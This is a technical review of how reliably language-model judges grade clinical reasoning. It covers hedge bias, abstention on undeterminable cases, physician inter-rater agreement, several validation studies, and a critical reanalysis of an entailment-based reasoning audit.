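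### Judges that punish hedges

The best-known experiment on hedges isn't medical. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether *epistemic markers*, phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am certain", change a judge's verdict.

The researchers started with answers to trivia and search questions that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer twice without changing its meaning, once with a phrase expressing certainty and once with a phrase expressing doubt. The phrases came from a list of those that language models use most often. Human annotators checked the rewrites. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer. Its verdict shouldn't have depended on which version it saw, because the facts were the same.

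The table shows the effect of adding doubt to answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain → hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% |

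Hedging made four of the five judges accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, which lowered their sensitivity and raised their specificity. GPT-4-turbo changed slightly in the opposite direction. The effect also varied with the source of the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers fell by 19 points on these answers but by only 7 on answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

Confident or hedged wording hardly affected human judges. Three groups of three people graded 100 plain, confident or hedged answers, and their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%. Warning the model judges that such wording could be deceptive, or having them reason step by step, reduced their bias but didn't remove it.

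The bias could distort a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers alone, those answers won only 22.8% of the time.

Some of the inserted phrases are stronger than ordinary hedges, including "I don't know", "seems unlikely" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", the last of which makes up about a tenth of the insertions. If an answer says something "seems unlikely" and then states it, a judge could reasonably read that as a denial. This weakens the claim that the phrases left the meaning unchanged, although the human judges coped with them.

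More recently, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found a similar pattern in job interviews. Language models scoring candidates' answers gave hedged answers an average of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28, and every model tested preferred the confident answers.

A medical judge can favour hedged answers if it correctly applies a rubric that rewards them. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a method for training medical models with rubrics, includes a question about saffron tea for mild depression. The rubric deducts 10 points for stating that the tea works as well as other antidepressants and adds 7 for discussing the trial evidence while preserving the uncertainty about its effects. Neither this example nor the interview study repeats EMBER's test on clinical text, so nobody knows how large the bias is in that setting.

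### Why do UroReason's judges seem to do the opposite?

Kohli and colleagues write that judges often accept hedged clinical segments as trustworthy. But EMBER suggests that judges punish hedges, in which case those segments should have been among the easiest to reject.

UroReason gives only indirect evidence, because the paper has no separate figures for hedged segments. Its totals show that every judge accepted some of the 71 segments labelled "uncertain", though it is unknown how many of these contained a hedge. GPT-5.4-mini accepted at least 8 of the 71 and Qwen3-30B at least 65, even assuming that every segment they rejected was labelled "uncertain".

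The two findings are also compatible. EMBER measures how much a verdict changes when someone adds a hedge, while UroReason measures how many problematic segments a judge accepts overall. For example, a judge could accept 95% of vague clinical statements without a hedge and 85% with one. It would accept hedged statements less often but still accept most of them.

The tasks differ in ways that could matter even more:

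| | EMBER | UroReason |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge can compare with | A reference answer | The case only |
| Where the hedge comes from | GPT-4o inserted it | The model wrote it as part of its reasoning |
| Typical wording | "I'm not sure, but…" | "can occasionally cause", "consider" |
| What a good judge does with the hedge | Ignores it | Decides whether it is justified |
| Judges | Models from 2023–2024 | Models from 2025–2026 |

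How a judge treats hedges probably depends a lot on whether it has a reference answer. If it does, it only has to check whether two answers match, and an expression of doubt can make the match look incomplete. Without a reference answer, a hedge makes a statement harder to fault. For example, the claim that something may be a benign cause of pain is hard to prove but even harder to disprove.

Sometimes a hedge makes a statement correct, as "can occasionally" does in the segment about varicocele pain. The second-to-last row of the table also means that a judge biased against hedges would lose accuracy on EMBER but gain specificity on UroReason wherever the hedge was evasive.

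A hedge gives a judge only weak evidence of how confident the model was. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) estimated 13 models' confidence in their own sentences by asking each question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted the original. It then averaged the estimates for each hedging phrase. For Qwen3-4B, which is close to the model that wrote the UroReason traces, these averages were off by 0.10 on new questions from the same task and by 0.20 on other tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

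Qwen3-4B's ranking of phrases by confidence also varied between tasks. The correlation was 0.79, but it fell to 0.47 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. So whether the model hedges is a much better indicator of its confidence than whether it chooses "possibly" or "likely".

### An experiment that would settle it

The easiest first step would be to publish each judge's acceptance rate for hedged segments separately. That would show whether the judges accept these segments, but not whether they do so because of the hedging.

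To find the reason, researchers could prepare three versions of each hedged segment and leave the rest of the trace unchanged. One would keep the original hedge, one would have no hedge, and one would begin with an EMBER phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Physicians would have to relabel every version, since deleting a hedge can make a true statement false. Each judge would then grade each version twice, once with the physicians' plan for the patient and once without it.

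If only the EMBER phrase lowered acceptance, the wording would explain the conflict. If both kinds of hedge lowered acceptance only when the judge had the plan, the reference answer would explain it. If no hedge made a difference in either condition, the most likely explanation would be that newer judges no longer have the bias.

The experiment should include more than urology. Zhou and colleagues compared AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians signed and found that specialties differed considerably in how often their notes contained hedges. A phrase that looks evasive to a surgeon may be normal in another field.

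### When "unable to determine" is the correct answer

A judge that rejects every hedge in clinical reasoning would reject some correct answers, because sometimes the facts don't settle a question and the correct answer is that nobody can tell yet. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this problem, using 16 clinical scoring systems that add up points and compare the total with a threshold.

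One of them is the CHADS₂ score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or older, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Three invented patients are all 60 and don't have heart failure, and their records don't mention diabetes.

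| What the record states | Possible total | Is the patient at high risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke, normal blood pressure | 2–3 | Yes |
| No earlier stroke, high blood pressure | 1–2 | Unable to determine |
| No earlier stroke, normal blood pressure | 0–1 | No |

The same fact is missing for all three patients, but it could change the answer only for the second. The answer can't be determined if the lowest possible total is below the threshold and the highest possible total reaches it. "Unable to determine" is therefore correct for the second patient and needlessly cautious for the other two.

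Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models on 94 cases like these. With a plain prompt, the models were right on 93–100% of cases with complete information and 80–100% of cases where the missing facts didn't matter, but on only 11–64% of cases where the missing facts did matter. They usually gave a definite answer when they should have declined. The study tested each model only on scoring systems it had first explained correctly, so these failures aren't due to ignorance of the rules.

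The researchers then analysed 125 wrong answers from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In 102 of them, the model had filled in a missing fact with a plausible value, often by treating a finding that the case didn't mention as absent. A judge that makes the same assumption will not detect that the fact is missing.

A third prompt told the models to choose "unable to determine" unless they were very confident. Accuracy on the open cases rose for every model, from 0.11 to 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.57 to 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.5. Watanabe and colleagues warn of a trade-off, because across all models and prompts, higher accuracy on open cases tended to go with lower accuracy on the cases that could be settled (correlation −0.45).

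Their results for individual models are more encouraging. Only two of the eight models, Llama 4 Maverick (0.81 to 0.62) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.80 to 0.72), lost accuracy on the cases that could be settled when the prompt changed from plain to cautious. Caution therefore doesn't always lead to needless abstention, but even with the cautious prompt, most models got at least three in ten of the open cases wrong.

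These were mostly tests of answering, but in one part, which was closer to judging, each model graded its own answer as correct or incorrect in a new session. Keeping only the answers a model marked correct didn't improve accuracy on the open cases, so the models were poor at detecting their own premature conclusions.

A short program can check whether a score leaves the answer uncertain, as one did with the Alvarado score for appendicitis. But most diagnoses have no fixed list of facts to check. To assess a hedge such as "the cause of the pain is uncertain", a judge would have to consider which missing findings could change the plan and whether the trace proposes to look for them.

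The judge may also lack the information to grade a segment. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether automatic judges can recognise this and abstain. UroReason doesn't test whether they can, because its judges, unlike its physicians, had no "uncertain" label and no way to pass a segment to a person.

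## Do physicians agree on which statements should be rejected?

Specificity and J both treat the physicians' labels as correct. If two physicians would often label the same segment differently, a judge could lose points just for giving the same label as the other physician. Kohli and colleagues don't report how often their two annotators agreed, so the best evidence on physician agreement comes from other medical benchmarks.

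### Agreement beyond chance

OpenAI's HealthBench has the largest public collection of such labels. Physicians read a model's response to a health conversation and one criterion, such as whether the response tells the user to seek emergency care, and marked whether the response met it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analyses 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 response-criterion pairs, and two physicians graded nearly every pair. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

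Agreement of 77.5% sounds fairly good, but the physicians marked 77% of all criteria as met. Two people who said "met" 77% of the time at random would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For HealthBench, observed agreement is 0.775 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.646, so a rough calculation gives (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36.

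In *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed slightly less often, on 75.6% of criteria. But they marked only about half of the criteria as met, so chance agreement was lower and their kappa was higher, at 0.51.

UroReason's labels split almost evenly into sound and problematic segments, so each judge's kappa is nearly the same as its J. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is therefore not far below the level of agreement among HealthBench's physicians. The weakest judges, with a kappa of 0.08 or less, are too far below it for ordinary disagreement between physicians to explain the gap.

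### How HealthBench's grader compares with physicians

OpenAI compared the verdicts of HealthBench's automatic grader, GPT-4.1, with the physicians' verdicts, and compared each physician with the others. It used macro F1, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and beat the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) points out that random verdicts would score about 0.50 on this measure, so 0.709 is less impressive than 71% accuracy would be on a scale that starts at zero.

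GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but it may have made different kinds of mistakes. The agreement score also depends on who the physicians are. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, had two groups of physicians grade the same responses. A GPT-5.1 judge scored 0.779 against the first group, who were mostly residents, and 0.738 against the second, who were mostly attending physicians.

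Newer judges do well on this kind of task. *JHealthBench-L* tested five models from 2026 in nine configurations and compared their grades with labels that physicians had settled after reviewing their disagreements. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.59 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.70 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.51 between the two physicians. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because a settled label contains fewer slips than one physician's first opinion. Surprisingly, all nine configurations gave the responses lower total scores than the physicians' labels did, so these judges were too strict when they had a specific criterion to check.

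### Where the disagreement lies

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* uses a statistical model to divide the variation in the met/not-met labels into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others in general |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Everything else | 81.8% | Whatever is particular to the case, plus inconsistency within each physician |

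A few harsh or lenient physicians explain little of the disagreement. The study identified seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, and removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The paper overstates disagreement about particular cases by attributing the whole 81.8% to it. The model has no term for the case itself, so that figure also includes real differences between responses, such as when both physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and another does not. A rough correction using the disagreement rate suggests that a large share of the total variation, about 60%, is still disagreement within cases that general strictness doesn't explain. A little over 20% seems to be differences between responses that physicians agree on.

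The features tested in the study were poor predictors of which cases divide physicians. The criterion explained only 4–7% of the variation in disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed reliably. Predictions from simple features such as response length had an AUC of only 0.58.

Missing information was one of the few features that mattered to whether physicians agreed. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

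| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

When a conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. The odds hardly changed when medicine had no settled answer (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.82 to 1.25). Physicians can apparently agree on how a response should handle an open medical question, provided they know the facts of the case.

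This is a correlation, and the criteria may explain part of it. Physicians disagreed most about criteria on whether a response sought more context (30% of cases), and those criteria probably apply more often when context is missing. They disagreed least about criteria on hedging (19%). The uncertainty categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if every gap in the case descriptions were filled.

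### What this means for cases and labels

The easiest way to improve a benchmark like UroReason is to describe each case more fully. For example, if the case of the boy with the varicocele doesn't give the size of each testis, one physician may assume that the earlier ultrasound found them equal, and another that nobody measured them. They could then label the recommendation against further imaging differently even though they agree about the medicine, and an automatic judge also has to guess about the missing measurements.

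Shorter segments might help too. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom et al., 2026), a review of automatic judges in healthcare, describes VeriFact, a system that checks hospital summaries against patients' records. Clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact agreed 88.5% of the time on single claims extracted from model-written summaries, but only 66.6% of the time on whole sentences written by humans. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets also differ in authorship. But a 40-word UroReason segment often contains several claims, and two physicians who agree about every claim could still disagree about whether one weak claim is enough to reject the segment.

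Benchmarks could also publish each physician's label, not just the final one. Researchers could then score a judge separately on segments where physicians agreed and segments where they disagreed. A judge that fails only where physicians disagreed has a much smaller problem than one that accepts statements every physician rejects. If Kohli and colleagues' two physicians labelled the segments independently, the data for this already exist.

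Some disagreement will remain because a physician may judge the same case differently the second time. In one study that the HealthBench analysis cites, pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that aren't clearly cancer) repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from this inconsistency.

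### Accuracy and completeness

If unstable labels were the whole explanation, judges and physicians should have trouble with the same questions. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this because it measured agreement on two qualities of the same answers. Four language models answered questions taken from YouTube comments about eye problems. A panel of two models, with a third to break ties, judged each answer against a reference answer. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident (a doctor in specialist training) independently rated 640 of the answers by the same rules.

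| Pair | Kappa for accuracy | Kappa for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and ophthalmologist | 0.788 | 0.436 |
| Judge and resident | 0.745 | 0.471 |
| Ophthalmologist and resident | 0.664 | 0.572 |

The judge agreed with each physician more than the physicians agreed with each other on accuracy, but less on completeness. Kappa between the two physicians was only 0.09 lower for completeness than for accuracy, while kappa between the judge and the ophthalmologist was 0.35 lower. Completeness is somewhat harder for everyone to grade, but the judge had additional difficulty with it.

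The accuracy figures overstate the judge's performance because the ophthalmologist had also written the reference answers, so the judge was partly comparing the answers with that physician's own opinion. The researchers also chose the sample so that about half of the answers were ones the judge had called inaccurate, which makes kappa hard to compare with a figure from an ordinary sample. The completeness task was easy because an answer counted as complete if it addressed every medical question the user had explicitly asked, even if it left out a warning the user needed. DeLucia and colleagues' judges, which had to find clinically important omissions, did much worse.

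Genovese and colleagues find a similar pattern across the studies they review. In one study, three experts and five open models rated the same 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts' majority rating 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68.2% on missing content, 70.0% on the extent of possible harm and 48.6% on empathy. Genovese and colleagues warn that some of the high figures may hide blind spots, because seriously harmful answers were rare.

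### Judges that fail where physicians agree

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as judges on five sets of clinical reasoning tasks that physicians had already scored. The models were given the original scoring rubrics. On three of the five sets, the best judge agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with each other. The largest shortfall was on the Grey Matters cases, which are the most similar to UroReason's because they test decisions about managing a patient. Physicians agreed with each other on 95% of those scores, and the best judge agreed with them on 84%. Correcting for chance agreement narrowed the gap.

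The judges also differed from one another in ways that noise in the physicians' labels can't explain. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. All three were scored against the same physicians, so noisy labels would have lowered agreement for all of them. No judge was consistently lenient or strict. Claude's average score, for example, was 17 percentage points below the physicians' on one task and 4 points above it on another.

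Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, looked more directly at what happens when experts agree. They tested six open-weight models on four sets of German texts from a university hospital:

- summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports, which clinicians rated on a five-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness
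- summaries of nursing records, rated in a similar way
- 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a human and one by a model, from which clinicians chose the better
- 710 sections of letters explaining cancer test results to patients, in which two oncologists marked errors

The researchers ran each judge with a basic prompt, one with detailed rules and one with examples. They also combined three of the judges by majority vote.

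On the patient letters, the judges' recall (the share of sections with a major or critical error that a judge flagged) ranged from 0.13 to 0.90. Both extremes came from the prompt with detailed rules, with MedGemma-27B scoring lowest and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model highest. But Qwen3 also raised many false alarms, and its overall agreement with the oncologists was the lowest of any configuration, so its high recall doesn't mean it was good at telling safe sections from harmful ones.

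Pakull and colleagues grouped the ratings for the two sets of summaries by how strongly the experts agreed. They report that judges diverged from the experts most where the experts were unanimous. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems because the measure compares the whole spread of ratings, which, as they explain, gives judges worse scores when experts agree. For example, a judge that gives a summary 5 points matches none of the experts' ratings if four clinicians all give it 4, but matches half of them if two give it 4 and two give it 5. The judges did slightly better on the unanimous items by a simpler measure, the average distance between the judge's rating and the experts' middle rating.

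The simpler measure is still evidence that unstable labels alone don't explain the judges' errors. If unstable labels caused most of the errors, the errors should have nearly disappeared when every expert gave the same rating, but they shrank only modestly.

Two other results from the audit support this. First, the judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices, depending on the model, when the researchers swapped the order of the two discharge summaries. No change to the experts' labels could make both the original choice and the reversed one right. Second, the errors mostly went in one direction on each measure, whereas random mistakes in the labels would have produced errors in both directions. The judge that the researchers selected for the ratings, gpt-oss-120B with examples, rated the report summaries an average of 0.66 points too high for accuracy and 0.48 points too low for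 thoroughness.

### What changes when a judge replaces the panel

Pakull and colleagues also worked out how often the final decision would have changed if a judge had replaced the experts. For each format, they used a judge that had agreed well with the experts.

| Decision | Judge | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary | gpt-oss-120B, with examples | 57.2% of ratings changed | 48.5–64.8% |
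| Choosing the better discharge summary | gpt-oss-120B, with examples | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9–58.4% |
| Flagging serious errors in letters | Qwen3-235B, with rules | 10% of errors missed | 5–18% |

The first figure needs context because it counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5, and because clinicians also differ from one another. Most judges were about as close to the experts' middle rating as the human benchmark was on the nursing summaries, but all of them were further from it than the benchmark on the report summaries.

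The choice between discharge summaries matters more for anyone using a judge to decide whether a model is ready to replace human writing. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary 84.6% of the time and the model's 7.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. The judge preferred the model's summary 33.7% of the time. When the six models changed their choice after a swap, all of them leaned towards machine-written text, including models from different families from the one that wrote the summaries. A hospital relying on such a judge would overrate the model.

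These results come from one hospital and from open models, which the researchers chose because European privacy rules restrict sending patient data to outside companies. The texts are documents rather than reasoning traces. But gpt-oss-120B was also one of the judges in UroReason, where it rejected only 21% of the problematic segments.

### A judge that agreed with physicians

In Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the judge did far better. It graded a virtual assistant that answers patients' questions about their operations at the Mayo Clinic, such as when to stop eating or what to do about a wound. The test used 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Physicians and the judge put each exchange into one of four categories:

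| | Handled well | Handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Question about the patient's procedure** | Accurate, relevant and safe answer | Wrong, incomplete or missing answer, or the wrong advice about emergencies |
| **Anything else, such as insurance** | Declined or redirected | Answered anyway |

The judge chose the same category as the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. When the researchers reduced the categories to correct and incorrect, it accepted 94.6% of the correct responses and rejected 90.2% (322 of 357) of the incorrect ones. Its J was therefore 0.85, compared with at most 0.31 on UroReason. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older, low-cost model. It had also written the responses, so it rejected those 322 despite a possible preference for its own work.

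This task is in several ways easier than grading a urology trace. The questions are mostly routine, and the assistant is supposed to answer from approved patient education material. The judge could read the passages the assistant had retrieved and search a separate collection of clinical guidance, whereas a UroReason judge had to supply facts from memory, such as that boys with varicoceles need follow-up. Some failures, such as not answering or sending a patient to the emergency department for a minor symptom, are easier to spot than a weak inference.

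The judge also had much better instructions. Its prompt set out a series of decisions, with worked examples and rules for borderline cases. Before the test, the researchers had refined it by comparing the judge's verdicts with physicians' on 132 simulated questions. The labels were probably also more stable than most, because two physicians classified every exchange separately and then resolved their disagreements.

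The judge's mistakes suggest that the instructions mattered. It rejected 50 answers that the physicians had accepted, and for half of them the stated reason was that the answer was incomplete or not specific enough. Unlike the UroReason prompt, Collaco and colleagues' rules explicitly counted an incomplete answer as a failure.

But physicians can disagree even when the categories are clear. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into the three risk classes of a European cardiology guideline. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.44, and each clinician's agreement with the settled answers (kappa) ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. So the four categories probably explain only part of the perioperative judge's success, and the approved guidance and carefully settled labels may have mattered just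 as much.

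## Can a judge check how the reasoning is supported instead of whether it sounds right?

A judge that labels a whole clinical segment has to weigh its medicine, logic and wording at once. Kohli and colleagues propose an audit in which a language model decides something much narrower, whether one statement follows from another. A short program then combines the answers to work out which segments trace back to the facts of the case. The audit rejects far more of the problematic clinical segments than direct judging with the same models, but it also rejects almost half of the sound ones.

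### Four labels for a link

The small question is a form of natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling how one text relates to another. The audit uses four labels. In this invented example, the premise is "The boy has a dull ache, and ultrasound shows a varicocele."

| Label | Meaning in the audit | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The premise establishes the conclusion | The boy has a varicocele |
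| Implied | The premise gives weak but meaningful support | The varicocele is causing the ache |
| Neutral | The premise gives too little support | The boy's testes are the same size |
| Contradiction | Both can't be true | The ultrasound was normal |

Most NLI schemes have only three labels and would call the second conclusion neutral. Kohli and colleagues added "implied" to capture abduction, citing *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) for the idea. But that paper uses the label more strictly. If Sophie is invited to a party and answers that she is too tired, a reader can safely conclude that she would rather not go, so the text implies it. A merely plausible explanation, such as the varicocele causing the ache, would still be neutral.

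No existing dataset shows how well models apply the looser label, and even the stricter one is hard for them. Havaldar and colleagues found that models trained on standard NLI datasets recognised 91–98% of explicit entailments but only 50–71% of implied ones. Kohli and colleagues therefore use general-purpose language models to label the links, but they don't report how accurate those labels are.

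Their prompt also doesn't clearly separate "implied" from "neutral". The model is supposed to choose "implied" if the conclusion needs an intermediate bridge that the premise lacks, and "neutral" if it requires intermediate reasoning that the premise lacks. Nearly every clinical inference depends on some unstated medical knowledge, so either label could apply, and the choice can decide whether a segment passes.

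### From links to verdicts

The case is segment S1, and the trace starts at S2. For each segment, the model labels the link from every earlier segment and every pair of earlier segments, because a conclusion may depend on two facts together.

The program then drops neutral links and counts contradictions against the segment. It keeps entailment links of any length, but keeps an implied link only if the nearest premise is one or two segments back, on the theory that weak support from further away often reflects only a shared topic. It also drops pairs of premises that add nothing beyond what a single premise provides.

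An *AND-OR search* runs over the remaining links. A segment needs only one supporting set of premises (the OR), but every premise in that set must trace back to the case (the AND).

```
label every link P -> Sj, where P is one or two earlier segments
drop neutral links, distant implied links and redundant pairs

grounded(S1) = yes
grounded(Sj) = yes, if at least one remaining P -> Sj
               has only grounded premises

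verdict(Sj):
    contradicted by its premises  -> flag
    no remaining support links    -> ORPHAN
    grounded(Sj)                  -> SUPPORTED
    otherwise                     -> UNSUPPORTED
```

An orphan has no usable support, while an unsupported segment has support that always depends on a premise that fails. For scoring, the audit accepts supported segments and rejects the rest.

The real program searches backward from each segment, trying the strongest and nearest links first, and limits how many routes it explores. Links run only from earlier segments to later ones, so the search can't loop.

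Checking support this way takes many more questions than direct judging, which grades the whole trace in one call. The urology trace has nine segments after the case, which makes 165 possible links to label.

### The audit on the urology case

The table shows what the audit found in the trace that ended by advising against further imaging.

| Segment | Claim | Support left after pruning | Verdict |
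|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | The pain faded by itself | S1 | Supported |
| S3 | The cause is "benign vascular or mechanical" | S1 | Supported |
| S4 | Varicoceles can occasionally ache | S1, or S2 with S3 | Supported |
| S5 | An emergency is unlikely | None | Orphan |
| S6 | The narrowed opening isn't related to the pain | None | Orphan |
| S7 | The pain is varicocele discomfort that will resolve | None | Orphan |
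| S8 | Reassure the boy and monitor him | S4 with S5 | Unsupported |
| S9 | Investigate the narrowing only if symptoms appear | None | Orphan |
| S10 | No more imaging or referral | S5 with S6, S7 with S8, or S8 with S9 | Unsupported |

S4 passes easily because either of its two routes would be enough. S7, the diagnosis, has no route. S10, the advice against imaging, has three routes but fails because each includes at least one failed segment. This seems like the kind of check a direct judge should make, because it tests whether the statements leading to a recommendation have any support themselves.

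The audit also makes mistakes. It passes S3, which the physician faulted for not explaining the cause. A vague claim is easy to support, so checking links won't reveal the vagueness. The audit also flags S5 and S9, which the physician accepted.

The false alarm on S5 may come from the pruning rule. The evidence for S5 is in the case, four segments earlier. If the model labelled the link between them "implied", the program would have deleted it for being too distant.

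The audit's best results, its rejections of the bad recommendations in S8 and S10, depend on its false alarms on S5 and S9. If it had accepted S5, as the physician did, S8 would have passed. If it had accepted S9 as well, S10, the advice against further imaging, would also have passed, because S8 and S9 would have supported it. The growth of the boy's testis, which was the physician's concern, plays no part in the rejection of either recommendation.

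### Orphans in medicine, broken chains in mathematics

Kohli and colleagues ran the audit on the clinical cases and the olympiad proofs, using four open-weight models to label the links. The kinds of failure differed between the two subjects.

| Model labelling the links | Orphans per unsupported segment, clinical | Orphans per unsupported step, maths | Clinical shares (unsupported, orphan) | Maths shares (unsupported, orphan) |
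|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.0 | 1.2 | 6.6%, 46.2% | 26.4%, 32.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.1 | 0.8 | 6.2%, 37.7% | 33.2%, 26.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5.8 | 1.3 | 6.9%, 40.3% | 22.9%, 29.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 1.1 | 9.8%, 42.6% | 28.7%, 31.4% |

Orphans and unsupported segments are about equally common in mathematics, but the clinical traces contain between 4.3 and 7.0 orphans for every unsupported segment. Kohli and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning tends to fail because a chain of steps breaks, while clinical reasoning tends to fail because it includes claims that were never connected to anything.

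That is plausible, and the pattern holds for all four models. But the pruning rule would produce some of the same contrast even if the reasoning were equally good. Clinical segments often interpret the case directly, and their link from the case is often only "implied". From S4 onward, the case is at least three segments back, so the program deletes every implied link from the case alone. This affects 225 of the 305 clinical segments. Mathematical steps have more entailment links, which the program keeps at any distance.

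The simplest test would be to exempt the case from the distance rule, since a patient's history doesn't become less relevant as the trace gets longer. If most of the orphans remained, the explanation from Kohli and colleagues would be much stronger. They set the distance threshold at three and treat it as adjustable, but don't report how changing it affects the number of orphans.

Contradictions are rare in the clinical traces. Subtracting the orphan and unsupported segments from all those the audit rejected leaves only about 2–4% of segments. This fits the idea that weak clinical steps usually don't contradict the facts.

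### How much of the improvement is real?

The audit looks much better than direct judging on balanced F1, the headline measure. With Qwen3-30B, for example, the score rises from 0.079 to 0.549. The last column of the table shows a comparison that Kohli and colleagues didn't make. It takes each judge's direct verdicts and randomly rejects between 43% and 48% of the segments the judge had accepted.

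| Model | Audit sensitivity / specificity | Youden's J, direct → audit | Balanced F1, direct → audit | Balanced F1, direct with random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.525 / 0.641 | 0.157 → 0.166 | 0.340 → 0.577 | 0.545 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.563 / 0.586 | 0.078 → 0.149 | 0.187 → 0.574 | 0.521 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.519 / 0.607 | 0.216 → 0.126 | 0.370 → 0.559 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.594 / 0.510 | −0.003 → 0.104 | 0.079 → 0.549 | 0.499 |

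A judge that rejects segments by coin toss uses no information about them, yet it would produce at least 86% of the audit's gain in balanced F1 for every model, and all of it for Gemma 4. The direct judges scored badly mainly because they accepted almost everything. Any method that rejects about half the segments will score around 0.5 or higher unless it is worse than chance, so the similarity of the audit's scores across the four models is also less impressive.

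Youden's J, a more useful comparison, rises for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B, hardly changes for gpt-oss-120B and falls for Gemma 4. With so few segments, each audit J has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11, even if all segments are independent. The two increases could therefore be due to chance, and the audit with Qwen3-30B isn't clearly better than guessing.

The results look worse by d′, which falls from 0.83 to 0.42 for gpt-oss-120B, from 0.70 to 0.38 for gpt-oss-20B, and from 1.51 to 0.32 for Gemma 4. Only Qwen3-30B improves, from about zero to 0.26. These figures depend on the bell-curve assumption, and the ones for direct judging are uncertain because the judges rejected so few sound segments (Gemma 4 rejected only two). But they show no sign that the audit generally makes a model better at recognising bad reasoning.

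The best audit also falls short of the best direct judge. Its J is 0.166, compared with 0.307 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though its balanced F1 is slightly higher (0.577 against 0.560). Suppose a physician reviews everything that each method rejects:

- The audit with gpt-oss-120B rejects 169 segments, of which 93 are problematic.
- Sonnet 4.6 rejects 75 segments, of which 59 are problematic.

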